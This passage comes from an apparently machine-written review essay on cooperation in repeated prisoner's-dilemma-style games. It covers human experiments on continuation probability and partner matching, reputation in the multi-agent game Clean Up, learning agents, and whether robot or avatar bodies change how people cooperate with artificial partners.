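People are usually far more patient than jays. Experiments with people can also hide the partner's body, since two students at computer terminals know each other only through their choices. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play this way. No two students played each other in more than one game, and he arranged the pairings so that a student's choices could not affect how later partners behaved.

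A higher continuation probability also makes games longer on average, which might by itself make people cooperate more. Dal Bó separated the effect of game length from that of possible future rounds. In half the sessions, a student publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with w set at 0, 1/2 or 3/4, giving expected lengths of one, two and four rounds. In the other sessions, everyone knew that the games would last exactly one, two or four rounds. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three games of each treatment, when they were still learning.

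| Game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 9.2 | | | |
| Exactly one round | 10.3 | | | |
| w = 1/2 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Exactly two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |
| w = 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |

In the fourth round, students were more than three times as likely to cooperate if the game might continue. These students also cooperated more in the first round, when both groups could expect to play the same number of rounds, so the possibility of future rounds affected cooperation independently of the game's expected length.

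Playing more rounds increased cooperation even when the number of rounds was known, contrary to backward induction. First-round cooperation was 24 percentage points higher in four-round games than in one-round games, while raising w from 0 to 3/4 increased it by 37 points. Experimenters who compare two kinds of agent therefore need to match both the expected number of rounds and what the agents know about when the game will end.

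Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if w is at least 0.54 with the first set and 0.45 with the second. When w was 1/2, between these thresholds, both students cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. A modest change in the payoffs can therefore produce a sixfold difference in mutual cooperation between groups whose games are equally long.

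### Experience changes the size of the effect

Early experiments found only a weak effect of w. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) explain why in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, which pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of those early experiments, each person played only one repeated game for each value of w. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round after different amounts of practice, with the payoffs held fixed.

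| Repeated game | w = 0.105 | w = 0.895 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 62% | 14 points |
| Seventh | 30% | 69% | 39 points |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 81% | 61 points |

People seem to arrive with habits from elsewhere and adjust them to the game only after playing it several times. Researchers who compared agents after giving each one a single repeated game could easily miss most of the effect of repetition and then attribute the remaining differences to something else, such as the body.

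Even experienced players often defect when cooperation could be sustained. In the first round of the seventh game, 49 per cent cooperated where the payoffs and w could in theory sustain cooperation, compared with 14 per cent where they could not. This is partly because players don't know what their partner will do. Under a stricter test, a player should still do well to cooperate with a partner who is equally likely to defect always or to retaliate permanently after a defection. With the conventional payoffs, this raises the required w from 0.5 to 0.6. Cooperation in the seventh game was 56 per cent where the payoffs and w passed this test and 16 per cent elsewhere, but the variation remained large.

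The pooled evidence is less settled on random versus fixed endings. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite work by Lugovskyy and colleagues on public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common fund. Average contributions were no higher in games with random endings, but they fell more steeply between the first and last rounds in games with a fixed number of rounds.

### Fixed pairs and strangers

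John Duffy and Jack Ochs kept w at 0.9 and changed how partners were matched. Some students played a whole repeated game with one partner. Others were in groups of six or fourteen and played each round with a randomly chosen, anonymous member of their group. Dal Bó, citing a 2004 draft of their paper, reports cooperation rates of 55 per cent in fixed pairs and 6 per cent with rematching. The players were people at terminals in both cases, so their bodies cannot explain the 49-point difference.

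In theory, the strangers could have cooperated too. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that members of a group can sustain cooperation without recognising one another, and Glenn Ellison extended the theory in 1994. In Kandori's scheme, each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. Defection therefore spreads from the first victim to the whole group, and the culprit suffers along with everyone else, although nobody knows who it was.

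This contagious punishment can deter someone from defecting, for example in a group of four with the conventional payoffs. If we count only the points a player earns above the 1 point for mutual defection, each player gets 2 a round when both players cooperate, and someone who exploits a cooperator gets 4.

1. The culprit defects and gets 4. Two players are now defecting, the culprit and the victim.
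2. In the next round, these two meet each other with probability 1/3. Both get 0, and the defection does not spread.
3. With probability 2/3, they meet the two remaining cooperators instead. The culprit gets another 4, and from then on everyone defects and gets 0.

Let V be what the culprit can expect from step 2 onwards. Then V = (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × wV, which gives V = 8/(3 − w). Defecting does not pay if

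2/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + 8w/(3 − w),

which requires w to be at least about 0.69. The same calculation gives about 0.74 for a group of six, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair. The required w rises with the size of the group because a culprit in a larger group can exploit more people before the defection comes back round. A further condition is that victims must be willing to pass the punishment on, even though they could slow the collapse by continuing to cooperate.

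The same thresholds apply to the payoffs Duffy and Ochs chose, so groups of six had ample reason to cooperate at w = 0.9. But according to Dal Bó and Fréchette, cooperation fell to the level of one-round games after a little practice, in groups of both six and fourteen. This is more striking because each group stayed together from one repeated game to the next, so its members were more likely to meet again than w alone implied.

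Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari had more success with groups of four, using w = 0.95 and payoffs that made cooperation easier, and cooperation held steady from game to game. But one would expect fairly high cooperation with these payoffs even in a single round, and a later analysis classified about a third of the strategies as unconditional cooperation, which punishes nobody. Cooperation was lower in their groups of fourteen. Contagious punishment therefore seems mostly theoretical, at least among students who are strangers.

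Camera and Casari also varied what players knew. Some saw only their own partners' moves, some saw every move in the group without names, and some saw who had made each move. By the last game, cooperation was clearly higher in the groups that saw who had made each move than in the other two.

Players used this information for both direct and indirect reciprocity. In the second round, 89 per cent cooperated with a new partner who had cooperated with someone else in the first round, and 62 per cent cooperated with one who had defected. When they met the same partner again, the figures were 96 and 40 per cent. Information about who had done what was enough for reciprocity here, though a body is another way to make an individual recognisable.

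### A program in place of the partner

When two people play each other, they have more than w to consider. Each has to guess the other's strategy and may also care how much the other earns. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed most of these other considerations by having 100 students play against a computer program and telling them exactly how it worked. The program used permanent retaliation but started afresh in each game. The title calls the program a robot, but it had no body.

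Each student played 24 repeated games, four at each of six continuation probabilities (w) from 0.1 to 0.7. The screen showed the current probability and the move the program was about to make. With these payoffs, a student earned most on average by cooperating in every round when w was above 0.5 and defecting in every round when it was below. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent at w = 0.1 to 76 per cent at w = 0.7, a steeper rise than would be predicted from the pooled experiments in which people played each other.

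So people do not need a partner with a body, or even a living one, to respond strongly to the future of a game. Most of the effect of w remained when they played against a program that made later payoffs depend on present choices but offered no companionship and no one to be kind to.

The students still made many mistakes, and only two of the hundred followed the best policy throughout. Just over half cooperated at least once after defecting, although they knew that the program would never cooperate again. Students with lower scores on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to do this. Other students started by cooperating and then defected in a later round, perhaps hoping it was the last. Some of the unexplained cooperation and defection between people may therefore be mistakes with no social motive.

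Duffy and colleagues did not run the same games with human partners, so the steeper response could partly reflect the unusually clear instructions. Having a human partner may also matter, since Carter cites earlier work in which people found mutual cooperation more rewarding with a person than with a computer. To test whether the partner's body contributes to this, an experiment would need human and computer partners that follow the same known rule, with the human visible in some games and hidden in others. Even this experiment would vary only the partner's body, because the player making the choices would still be a person.

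## Simulated bodies with and without recognisable colours

In a video game, people and learning programs can control the same kind of simulated body, and an experimenter can vary how easily players tell one body from another. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with a game called Clean Up. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the experiment. Both papers describe 120 participants and give the same averages, so this report counts them as one experiment.

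### The river and the orchard

Five players each steer an avatar around a flat map, 23 squares by 16, with an orchard and a separate river. Each apple collected is worth a point. Pollution builds up in the river, and apples grow back more slowly as it spreads. In the version for people, apples grow back at full speed while pollution covers less than 30 per cent of the river, at half speed when it covers 45 per cent, and not at all beyond 60 per cent. Players can clean the river, but they cannot collect apples while cleaning.

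Everyone benefits from a clean river, whoever cleans it. To check that this produced a real dilemma, Hughes and colleagues looked at how players fared in practice. They counted a player as a cooperator if it cleaned for at least 76 time steps in an episode, and as a defector otherwise.

| Player | Average apples collected |
|---|---|
| Defector among four cooperators | 466 |
| Cooperator among four cooperators | 372 |
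| Cooperator among four defectors | 150 |
| Defector among four defectors | 110 |

Defecting brings the highest reward when everyone else cooperates. But a lone cooperator did better than players in groups with no cooperators, so Clean Up is closer to the game of chicken than to a strict prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each player wants the others to give way but would rather give way than have nobody do so. If these averages reflect the incentives, even a selfish player has some reason to clean, whether or not others can recognise that player.

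### What the players could see

Each of the 24 groups played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions. Half the groups started with each condition. In the identifiable condition, every avatar had its own colour, and five coloured bars showed how much each player had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, players saw the other four avatars in the same lavender and had one bar, which showed only their own cleaning. The map, controls and episode length stayed the same. Everyone played in both conditions, so differences between individuals cannot explain the results.

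The researchers also trained artificial agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. They trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition. The agents played a shorter game in which apples grew more slowly, so the figures below can be compared between conditions but not between people and agents.

| Group average | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
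|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Collective return (points) | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

All these differences between conditions are statistically significant (p < 0.0001). People cleaned 18 per cent more and earned 25 per cent more when they were identifiable. Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation, which is too strong, because anonymous groups still did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable ones. They also earned 982 points, whereas five defectors would have collected only about 550 apples between them.

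Groups did not earn noticeably more in the last episode of a condition than in the first, and the order of the conditions made no clear difference. Each comparison used only 12 groups, so it could have missed a small trend. Still, there is no sign that players needed a long shared history before the coloured avatars and bars had an effect.

### Taking turns and keeping territories

The turn-taking score is 0 if the same player makes every trip into the river to clean, and 1 if no player makes another trip until others have made at least four. Hughes and colleagues conclude that both people and agents solved the problem by taking turns.

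This is convincing for the identifiable agents but less so for people. If a random player made each trip, the score would average about 0.59, and people scored 0.58 and 0.62. A player already at the river also cannot enter it again, which produces some alternation without coordination. But chance alone would give a lower score in a group where some players clean much more often than others, so people may have rotated a little.

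In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 29 per cent of the effect of identifiability on people's earnings and 47 per cent of its effect on the agents' earnings. But nobody varied turn-taking separately, and groups that clean more may take more turns as a result.

Territoriality is 0 if all players use the same squares of the river and 1 if no two players share a square. It was higher under anonymity, for both people and agents. Players who cannot recognise each other might rely more on location, much as Axelrod and Hamilton proposed for animals. But players who spend less time at the river also overlap less by chance, so the drop in cleaning alone could explain the increase.

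### Colours and bars changed together

The experiment cannot show how much recognition contributed, because the identifiable condition added both colours and bars. Colours let a player connect an avatar's current actions with its earlier ones. The bars let a player monitor everyone's cleaning, even out of sight, and people could not see the whole map in 94 per cent of time steps. Both make it easier to identify who defected (a higher q, in the earlier notation).

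In a questionnaire afterwards, 94 per cent of players said they had paid attention to the display of five bars, compared with 33 per cent for the single bar. Players also rated how much they had worried about what others thought of their cleaning, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. These answers fit an explanation based on reputation. But the bars may also have helped independently of reputation, by showing players when nobody had cleaned lately and the river needed cleaning.

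Two more conditions would separate these effects: coloured avatars without the other players' bars, and lavender avatars with bars that are not labelled by player. If the unlabelled bars raised cleaning as much as the full display did, recognition would have added nothing. In Camera and Casari's experiment with people at terminals, attaching names to moves raised cooperation, which suggests that recognition would add something. But their players had no river to maintain, so information about the group's total effort was less useful to them.

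The anonymous condition also left players some ability to recognise each other. As Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, a person can follow one lavender avatar by eye for a short time while it stays nearby. Unlike an unsigned text message, a body that moves continuously through space has a brief identity even when it looks like all the others, so the experiment may understate the effect of removing identity altogether.

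### A penalty for falling behind the group

The agents responded to anonymity partly because the researchers had built in a reason to. Besides the points from the game, each agent received a second reward, which is never positive:

r = −α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning, and c̄ is the average for its group. Recent cleaning is a running total that shrinks by 3 per cent at every time step and rises by one whenever the agent cleans, so a step of cleaning loses half its weight after about 23 steps.

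The first term penalises an agent for cleaning less than the average. It is zero otherwise, because c̄ − c is then zero or negative. The second term penalises an agent for cleaning more than the average. Each agent had its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own β, between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty per unit was about fifteen times as large below the average as above it. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent five units below the average loses 13.5 and an agent five units above it loses 0.9.

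Hughes and colleagues interpret the first term as an aversion to having a worse reputation than others, and the second as an aversion to free riders. They relate the reward to competitive altruism, the idea that people compete to appear generous. But an agent gains nothing from being the most generous member of its group, and it avoids the penalty completely only by matching the average. If nobody cleans, everyone is at the average and there is no penalty. Once one agent cleans, the others fall below the average and are penalised. By the end of training, the penalty was small compared with the reward from apples, and Hughes and colleagues think it worked mainly by steering the agents towards cleaning as they learned.

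The formula also does not refer to any particular individual. An agent needs only how much it cleaned and the group's average, which it could calculate from an unlabelled total. So for the agents, the two conditions differed in monitoring at least as much as in recognition.

The two papers describe the anonymous condition differently. In the 2025 account, the researchers added heavy noise to the information about others' cleaning. In the 2021 account, McKee and colleagues left out the behaviour of any agent more than nine squares away. The results are identical, so the papers probably describe the same runs. Either way, agents had worse information about the average used to calculate their penalty, so anonymity changed the reward itself.

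The simulation therefore shows that a motive of this form can produce the same pattern as the human data, but not that people have this motive or that agents would develop a concern for reputation without being given one. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other models might fit equally well. They also list as a limitation that all their agents knew from the start that cleaning was what counted.

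### Agents with other motives

Most learning agents do not cooperate in Clean Up, but researchers have found several extra rewards that get them to. For example, some agents lose reward when they earn much more than the others, and some gain reward by influencing what others do. Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity should make no difference to such agents, because their rewards do not depend on who is who.

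This argument is untested, since they did not run these agents in both conditions. That comparison would be a useful control. If agents with no reputation reward also cleaned less under anonymity, the colours and bars would have to be helping in some other way, such as by making coordination easier.

One of their examples, *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), is less clear than they suggest. It grouped one selfish agent, the innovator, with four imitators, which received extra reward for matching the innovator's level of cleaning. The innovator learned to clean because the imitators copied it within the same episode, and the extra cleaning produced more apples for everyone. When copies of a trained innovator kept learning without imitators, cleaning and earnings soon fell.

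Hughes and colleagues say that identity has no effect on this kind of imitation, but the program gives each imitator direct access to the innovator's behaviour. An imitator that had to watch the innovator on the map would first need to tell it apart from the other three imitators. Whether anonymity matters to a simulated agent can therefore depend on what information its programmers give it directly, rather than through its simulated senses.

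### An identity without a body

Agents can also have identities without bodies or positions, as in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), where three agents play a prisoner's dilemma. At the start of each episode, every agent receives an identity vector, a list of 16 random numbers that all three can see and that works as its name until the episode ends. In each round, two randomly chosen agents play while the third watches. An episode lasts 20 rounds on average, and the agents can remember what has happened in it.

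Baker tested for indirect reciprocity by having a trained agent watch two other players until the last round, when it was paired for the first time with one that had always cooperated or always defected. Some agents defected much more often against the defector. To do this, an agent has to know which of the two players is now its partner, and the identity vector supplies that information.

Agents that trained only on their own payoffs never learned to reciprocate, even though they had the same vectors and memory. The successful agents had trained with a random share of one another's rewards, which changed from episode to episode, and each had only noisy information about who was sharing with whom. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner shares rewards with it has a reason to pay attention to how the partner behaves. Agents that trained with shared rewards but without this uncertainty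 also failed the test. Baker turned off reward sharing for all the tests, so the agents were playing the ordinary game.

Even the successful agents were unreliable in a harder test. An agent first played several rounds with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play a defector, and finally met both. It tended to favour the cooperative partner, but only if its training had included enough games against older versions of the agents.

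In Baker's two-player game, repetition was not enough to produce cooperation either. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, so both tit-for-tat conditions require w to be at least 0.5, and training used 0.9. The agents kept the same partner for the whole episode and saw its last move, but those trained only on their own payoffs ended up always defecting. This is probably because learners start out playing roughly at random, and defecting earns a higher payoff against a partner that does not yet reciprocate.

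Baker's method also produced cooperation in Clean Up, but the uncertainty made no difference there. Since the three agents needed uncertainty to reciprocate, this suggests that agents can solve Clean Up without reciprocating. This is another reason to doubt that a high level of cleaning must come from reputation.

### Choosing partners by their last move

Selfish learners can learn to cooperate without any extra reward if they can choose their partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents play a prisoner's dilemma for their own payoffs alone. In one version, each agent picks a partner every round after seeing every other agent's last move, and the chosen partner cannot refuse to play. In the other version, the program pairs agents at random.

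With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they went through several stages:

1. At first they chose partners more or less blindly and learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had become better at finding partners who had just cooperated, and they exploited them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, exploitation fell as more agents learned to defect against partners who had just defected.
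4. By 10,000 episodes, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and by 15,000 it made up a large majority of encounters.

The strategy that spread, which Anastassacos and colleagues call tit-for-tat, is usually indirect reciprocity, because an agent copies its partner's last move whoever that move was against. Unlike ordinary tit-for-tat, this strategy makes others less likely to choose an agent in the round after it punishes a defector, because the agent has itself just defected. For a time, agents that always cooperated earned more than those that punished defectors.

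These agents need very little identity or memory, since each agent's last move only has to remain attached to it until the next choice of partner. Partner choice made the difference, but it changed both whom the agents met and how often cooperators played. Anastassacos and colleagues name the extra games as one reason cooperation took hold, but they did not test the two changes separately. Since software can usually change partners more easily than a body can, partner choice could raise cooperation among disembodied agents and hide a benefit of having a body.

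### Reputation with less built in

More recent work varies some of the factors that Clean Up combined. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varies whether agents' opinions of one another reach no one else, agents within a certain distance, or everyone, while agents always know which individual they are judging. This reach affected cooperation both in a prisoner's dilemma with random regrouping and in Harvest, a game in which simulated bodies move around a map and can ruin an orchard by picking too many apples. In Harvest, an agent's position determines whom it can exchange opinions with, so moving a body also changes how reputation spreads. As in Clean Up, though, reputation is part of the agents' reward.

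Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, removed that reward. Ten agents meet in random pairs, and an agent cooperates by giving up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. The agents learn from the game's payoffs both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. They reached high levels of cooperation, while standard learners without a reputation mechanism learned to defect.

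Even here, Song and colleagues built in support for reputation. They gave every agent a separate score for each of the others, a component that updates the scores from experience, another that updates them from gossip, and a training penalty for disagreeing with its neighbours. Cooperation fell when they removed the gossip component, and it never appeared when they removed the experience component.

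The agents also learned rules unlike most human ideas of a good reputation. When every agent could gossip with every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with partners they had defected against.

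## Robots and bodiless agents in the same repeated game

The experiments with jays, students and coloured avatars kept the players' bodies the same and changed the game. *The Dark Side of Embodiment* (Correia, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) instead varied the partners' bodies. Each participant played a five-round game with two artificial partners, which were either robots in the room or text agents without bodies. The rules, the number of rounds and the partners' strategies stayed the same. Because the researchers fixed those strategies in advance, the experiment measures how people treat agents with and without bodies, but can't show whether having a body makes an agent more cooperative.

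### A band with one selfish member

In the game For The Record, three players form a band and release one album per round. *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, an earlier paper by the same group (Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues), gives the full rules.

1. Everyone starts with one point of instrument skill and no marketing skill. From the second round on, each player begins the round by adding a point to one of the two. Choosing the instrument counts as cooperating and choosing marketing counts as defecting.
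2. Each player rolls one six-sided die per point of instrument skill. The total for all three players is the album's value.
3. The album succeeds if its value at least equals the total of two twenty-sided dice, or of three such dice in the last two rounds.
4. After a success, each player takes either a fixed sum or an amount that depends on rolling one die per point of marketing skill.
5. After three failures, the band collapses and everyone loses all their earnings.

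Game theorists call this a collective-risk dilemma, because the whole group loses if its members contribute too little. An extra marketing die helps only its owner, while an extra instrument die adds an average of 3.5 to the album's value. The target for that value averages 21 at first and 31.5 later.

One partner always cooperated and the other always defected. The robots were two EMYS heads, which looked at the other players, showed emotions and spoke aloud. The text agents made the same remarks in speech bubbles. In both versions the game showed the partners' names, Emys and Glin, so even the text agents kept an identity from round to round.

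The analysis covered 111 people, 70 with robots and 41 with text agents. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Average result | Two robots | Two text agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices, out of 4 | 2.40 | 2.44 |
| Identification with the team | 3.87 | 2.93 |
| Competence of the cooperative partner | 4.79 | 6.28 |
| Competence of the selfish partner | 3.89 | 3.38 |
| Chose the cooperative partner for a future game | 79% | 98% |

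Neither cooperation rates (p = 0.572) nor trust in the team differed significantly between the two kinds of partner. All the other differences in the table are statistically significant. Participants felt more like part of the team with robots, but they distinguished less sharply between the helpful robot and the selfish one.

Correia and colleagues had expected people to cooperate more with robots and to judge a selfish robot more harshly than a selfish text agent. They suggest that the robots' gaze and expressions, which were much the same for both robots, drew attention away from how each one played. The "dark side" in the paper's title refers to the possibility that a body makes selfish behaviour easier to overlook.

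The earlier paper's figures suggest that this happened mainly when the team won. After a loss, 34 of 35 participants chose the cooperative robot as a future partner, but after a win only 21 of 35 did. Only one of the 41 people who played with text agents chose the selfish partner, so at least 21 of the 22 who won chose the cooperative one. People may have forgiven the selfish robot because its selfishness had not hurt the team.

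### How much the equal cooperation rates can show

The published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in cooperation that runs from 0.32 fewer cooperative choices with text agents than with robots to 0.40 more, or about 8 to 10 percentage points in either direction. For comparison, raising the continuation probability from 0 to 3/4 increased first-round cooperation by 37 points in Dal Bó's experiment, and Duffy and Ochs found a gap of 49 points between fixed pairs and strangers. At face value, the robots' bodies mattered much less than repetition or partner matching can, though they could still have had a modest effect.

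The figures call for caution, however, because the researchers seem to have added the text condition later, without assigning people to the two conditions at random. The 70 people who played with robots are evidently the same 70 as in the earlier paper, which reports the same average cooperation, the same competence rating for the cooperative robot and the same number of people (55) choosing that robot for a future game. The earlier paper also lists a version with bodiless agents as future work.

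The procedures also differed. Employees of an energy company played with the robots at their workplace after a researcher explained the rules in person. The text group was recruited on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and read a tutorial. The analysis excluded 48 of the 89 online participants for failing attention checks but kept everyone who had played with robots. Correia and colleagues note that the groups were similar in age and gender, and cite research in which online and laboratory participants behaved alike. But removing inattentive people from only one group could easily explain why that group noticed the partners' strategies more. *Too good to be true* (2024), an experiment on gifts from robots and people, has the same problem, because participants met physical agents in person and saw pictures of the others online.

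The robots may also have been harder to tell apart than the text agents. Both robots were versions of the same head, and the researchers reminded participants to keep track of which was which. Each text agent's speech bubbles always appeared in their own place on the screen. A body normally makes an individual easier to recognise, but two nearly identical bodies might help less than two labels.

The game left little room for a body to affect cooperation. Each participant made only four decisions. In every team, one partner always defected and the other always cooperated, so participants could not influence either by rewarding or punishing it. The researchers had also secretly fixed the dice and gave everyone the same reward, so participants' pay did not depend on their choices.

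The participants' choices may have depended more on the band's success than on their partners. Of the 70 people who played with robots, 24 cooperated, then defected, then cooperated, then defected. The first four albums failed, succeeded, failed and succeeded, so these players invested in the band after each failure and in themselves after each success. Anyone who plays like this will behave the same way with robots and text agents. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a large effect of robots' bodies on unconditional generosity in this game, but it provides almost no evidence about their effect on reciprocity.

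### Being in the room and having a body

Even with random assignment, a comparison of robots with text agents would not show which feature of the robots people responded to. Unlike the text agents, the robots had a physical form, were in the same room as the participant, spoke aloud and could use gaze and facial expressions.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015), a survey of earlier experiments, separates physical presence from physical embodiment. People responded more favourably to a robot in the room than to the same robot on video, a comparison that changes the robot's presence but not its form. They responded no differently to robots on video and animated characters on the same screen, which differ in form but are both physically absent. Li concluded that physical presence matters more than physical embodiment.

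This conclusion is about people's responses in general, and presence may matter less for cooperation. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, people readily helped a humanoid robot move books whether it was in the room or on live video. But this was a shared task in which nobody could gain by defecting.

Presence doesn't always help, either. Correia and colleagues describe two experiments by Jung and Lee with the robot dog AIBO and a virtual copy. People felt more strongly that the physical dog was a social companion when the dogs responded to touch or mouse clicks, but the virtual dog did better when neither responded. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) also attributes robots' advantage to presence, and notes that physical bodies had no benefit or a negative effect when people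 could not touch them. This may be because people are disappointed when they can't use a body they expected to be able to use.

### Several meanings of embodiment

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a body. Correia and colleagues use a social definition, under which an agent is embodied if it has a visible shape, physical or virtual. This definition includes animated faces but not text agents.

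Another definition relies on structural coupling, meaning that an agent and its environment can each change the other. This definition makes embodiment a matter of degree and does not require a body in the ordinary sense. The text agents would then be slightly embodied, because they respond to events in the game and affect what happens next.

A stricter view of embodiment requires the agent to sense and act through its body. The EMYS heads hardly meet this condition as players, because they talked and looked around but did not need their bodies to choose or carry out a move. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) observe in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* that most social robots can do their tasks without physically acting on their surroundings. Their bodies mainly add ways to communicate, such as gesture, gaze and the distance they keep from people.

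These definitions lead to different experiments. A study of visible form should compare a face with plain text, while a study of sensing and acting should give the agent a task it can do only with its body. Correia and colleagues tested the effect of a physically present, expressive partner, which is narrower than the effect of embodiment in general.

### Stereotypes that come with a body

Any visible body also has a particular appearance, and people may respond to that. In *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design*, Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch (2024) had 150 students negotiate with a GPT-4 agent. Half the design used text chat, and the other half gave the agent a simulated body with a voice and facial expressions. The body always looked like a Black man. Students played a buyer who wanted a refund for a basketball shirt, and better deals improved their chances in a prize draw.

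Unlike Correia and colleagues, these researchers assigned the conditions at random and ran both in person. The body had no significant effect on how good a deal male or female students got, but it lowered women's overall satisfaction with the negotiation and raised men's. On a seven-point scale, women averaged 5.12 with the text agent and 4.69 with the embodied one, while men averaged 4.89 and 5.33.

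The two changes are almost equal in size, so they would nearly cancel out in a group with as many men as women. An average effect of zero can therefore hide opposite effects on different people, which is another reason to be cautious about the equal cooperation rates with robots and text agents. Hale and colleagues could not tell whether people were responding to the agent's apparent gender or to its having a body. To find out, they would need to vary the avatar's appearance, which they plan to do.

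### One language model with three bodies

The most closely matched comparison comes from an escape room, where teams solve puzzles to get out. In *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues (2026) teamed two students with a plain computer box, an animated avatar or Abel, a very lifelike humanoid robot. All three agents used the same language model (ChatGPT-4), instructions and voice, and neither the avatar nor Abel used gestures or facial expressions. Other teams had three people and no agent.

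| Third team member | Teams | Escaped within 25 minutes | Messages per person | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 16 | 69% | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Avatar | 23 | 57% | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| Abel | 18 | 78% | 2.3 | 18.7 |
| Human | 20 | 85% | 7.6 | not compared |

Cominelli and colleagues see a possible dip at the intermediate level of embodiment, but they describe their evidence as exploratory. The groups are too small to support a stronger claim. If teams with the box had escaped as often as teams with Abel, only one or two more of the 16 would have got out.

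How people talked to the agents differed more clearly. They sent Abel fewer but longer messages and tended to address it by name. This fits Correia and colleagues' results, where a body affected how people related to their partners more than what they did. But everyone in an escape room wants the same outcome, so the experiment could not show whether people would resist a temptation to exploit the agent.

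### Looks and conduct in economic games

An older experiment found the same gap between feelings and choices in a game closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, had twenty men play ninety rounds against each of four supposed partners: a computer, a simple Lego robot, a humanoid robot and a man. All the partners' moves were random. Participants cooperated about 40 per cent of the time whoever they thought they were playing. The more human the partner looked, the more they enjoyed the game, the more intelligence they attributed to the partner, and the more activity they showed in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds.

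The equal rates of cooperation are weaker evidence than they seem. Mutual cooperation earned each player 20 points, and defecting on a cooperator also earned 20. Cooperating with a defector earned 10, and mutual defection earned nothing, so a player who only wanted points would never gain by defecting. Participants defected because the researchers had also told them to beat their partners, and the researchers had chosen the payoffs so that people would choose the two options about equally often. Participants had met their partners beforehand but could not see them while playing inside a brain scanner, so in Li's terms the robots had physical bodies but no physical presence.

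A partner's behaviour can make a much larger difference. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025), 131 children aged 8 to 10 watched a robot play with another child and then played with it themselves. They cooperated 81 per cent of the time if they had seen it cooperate and 36 per cent if they had not. The robot's body was the same in both cases, so its earlier behaviour accounts for the 45-point difference. The game resembled a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too, so the children needed to trust the robot but had no reason to exploit it.

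Adults also respond to a robot's conduct in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games*, Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross (2023) studied 70 people who played with a robot. According to the preprint, participants tended to copy the robot's previous move, although its moves were random. People may also play more empathetically when the robot would lose its memory if it lost the game, according to an experiment cited in *The Emotional Dilemma* (2023).

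An agent doesn't need a body for people to cooperate with it. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people exchanged messages and then played prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner in each round. They cooperated as often with language-model agents designed to be fair as with other people, even when they knew the agents were machines. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated. Wang and colleagues note that giving machines human-like faces had shown little effect in earlier work.

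A broader review suggests that the type of game matters. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 146 studies in which artificial and human partners performed equally well. People were less generous to artificial partners, for example when dividing money the partner had no say over, but their strategic choices in economic games did not differ significantly. If bodies mainly affect sympathy, a one-sided gift might reveal an effect that a strategic game would miss.

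### More than one session

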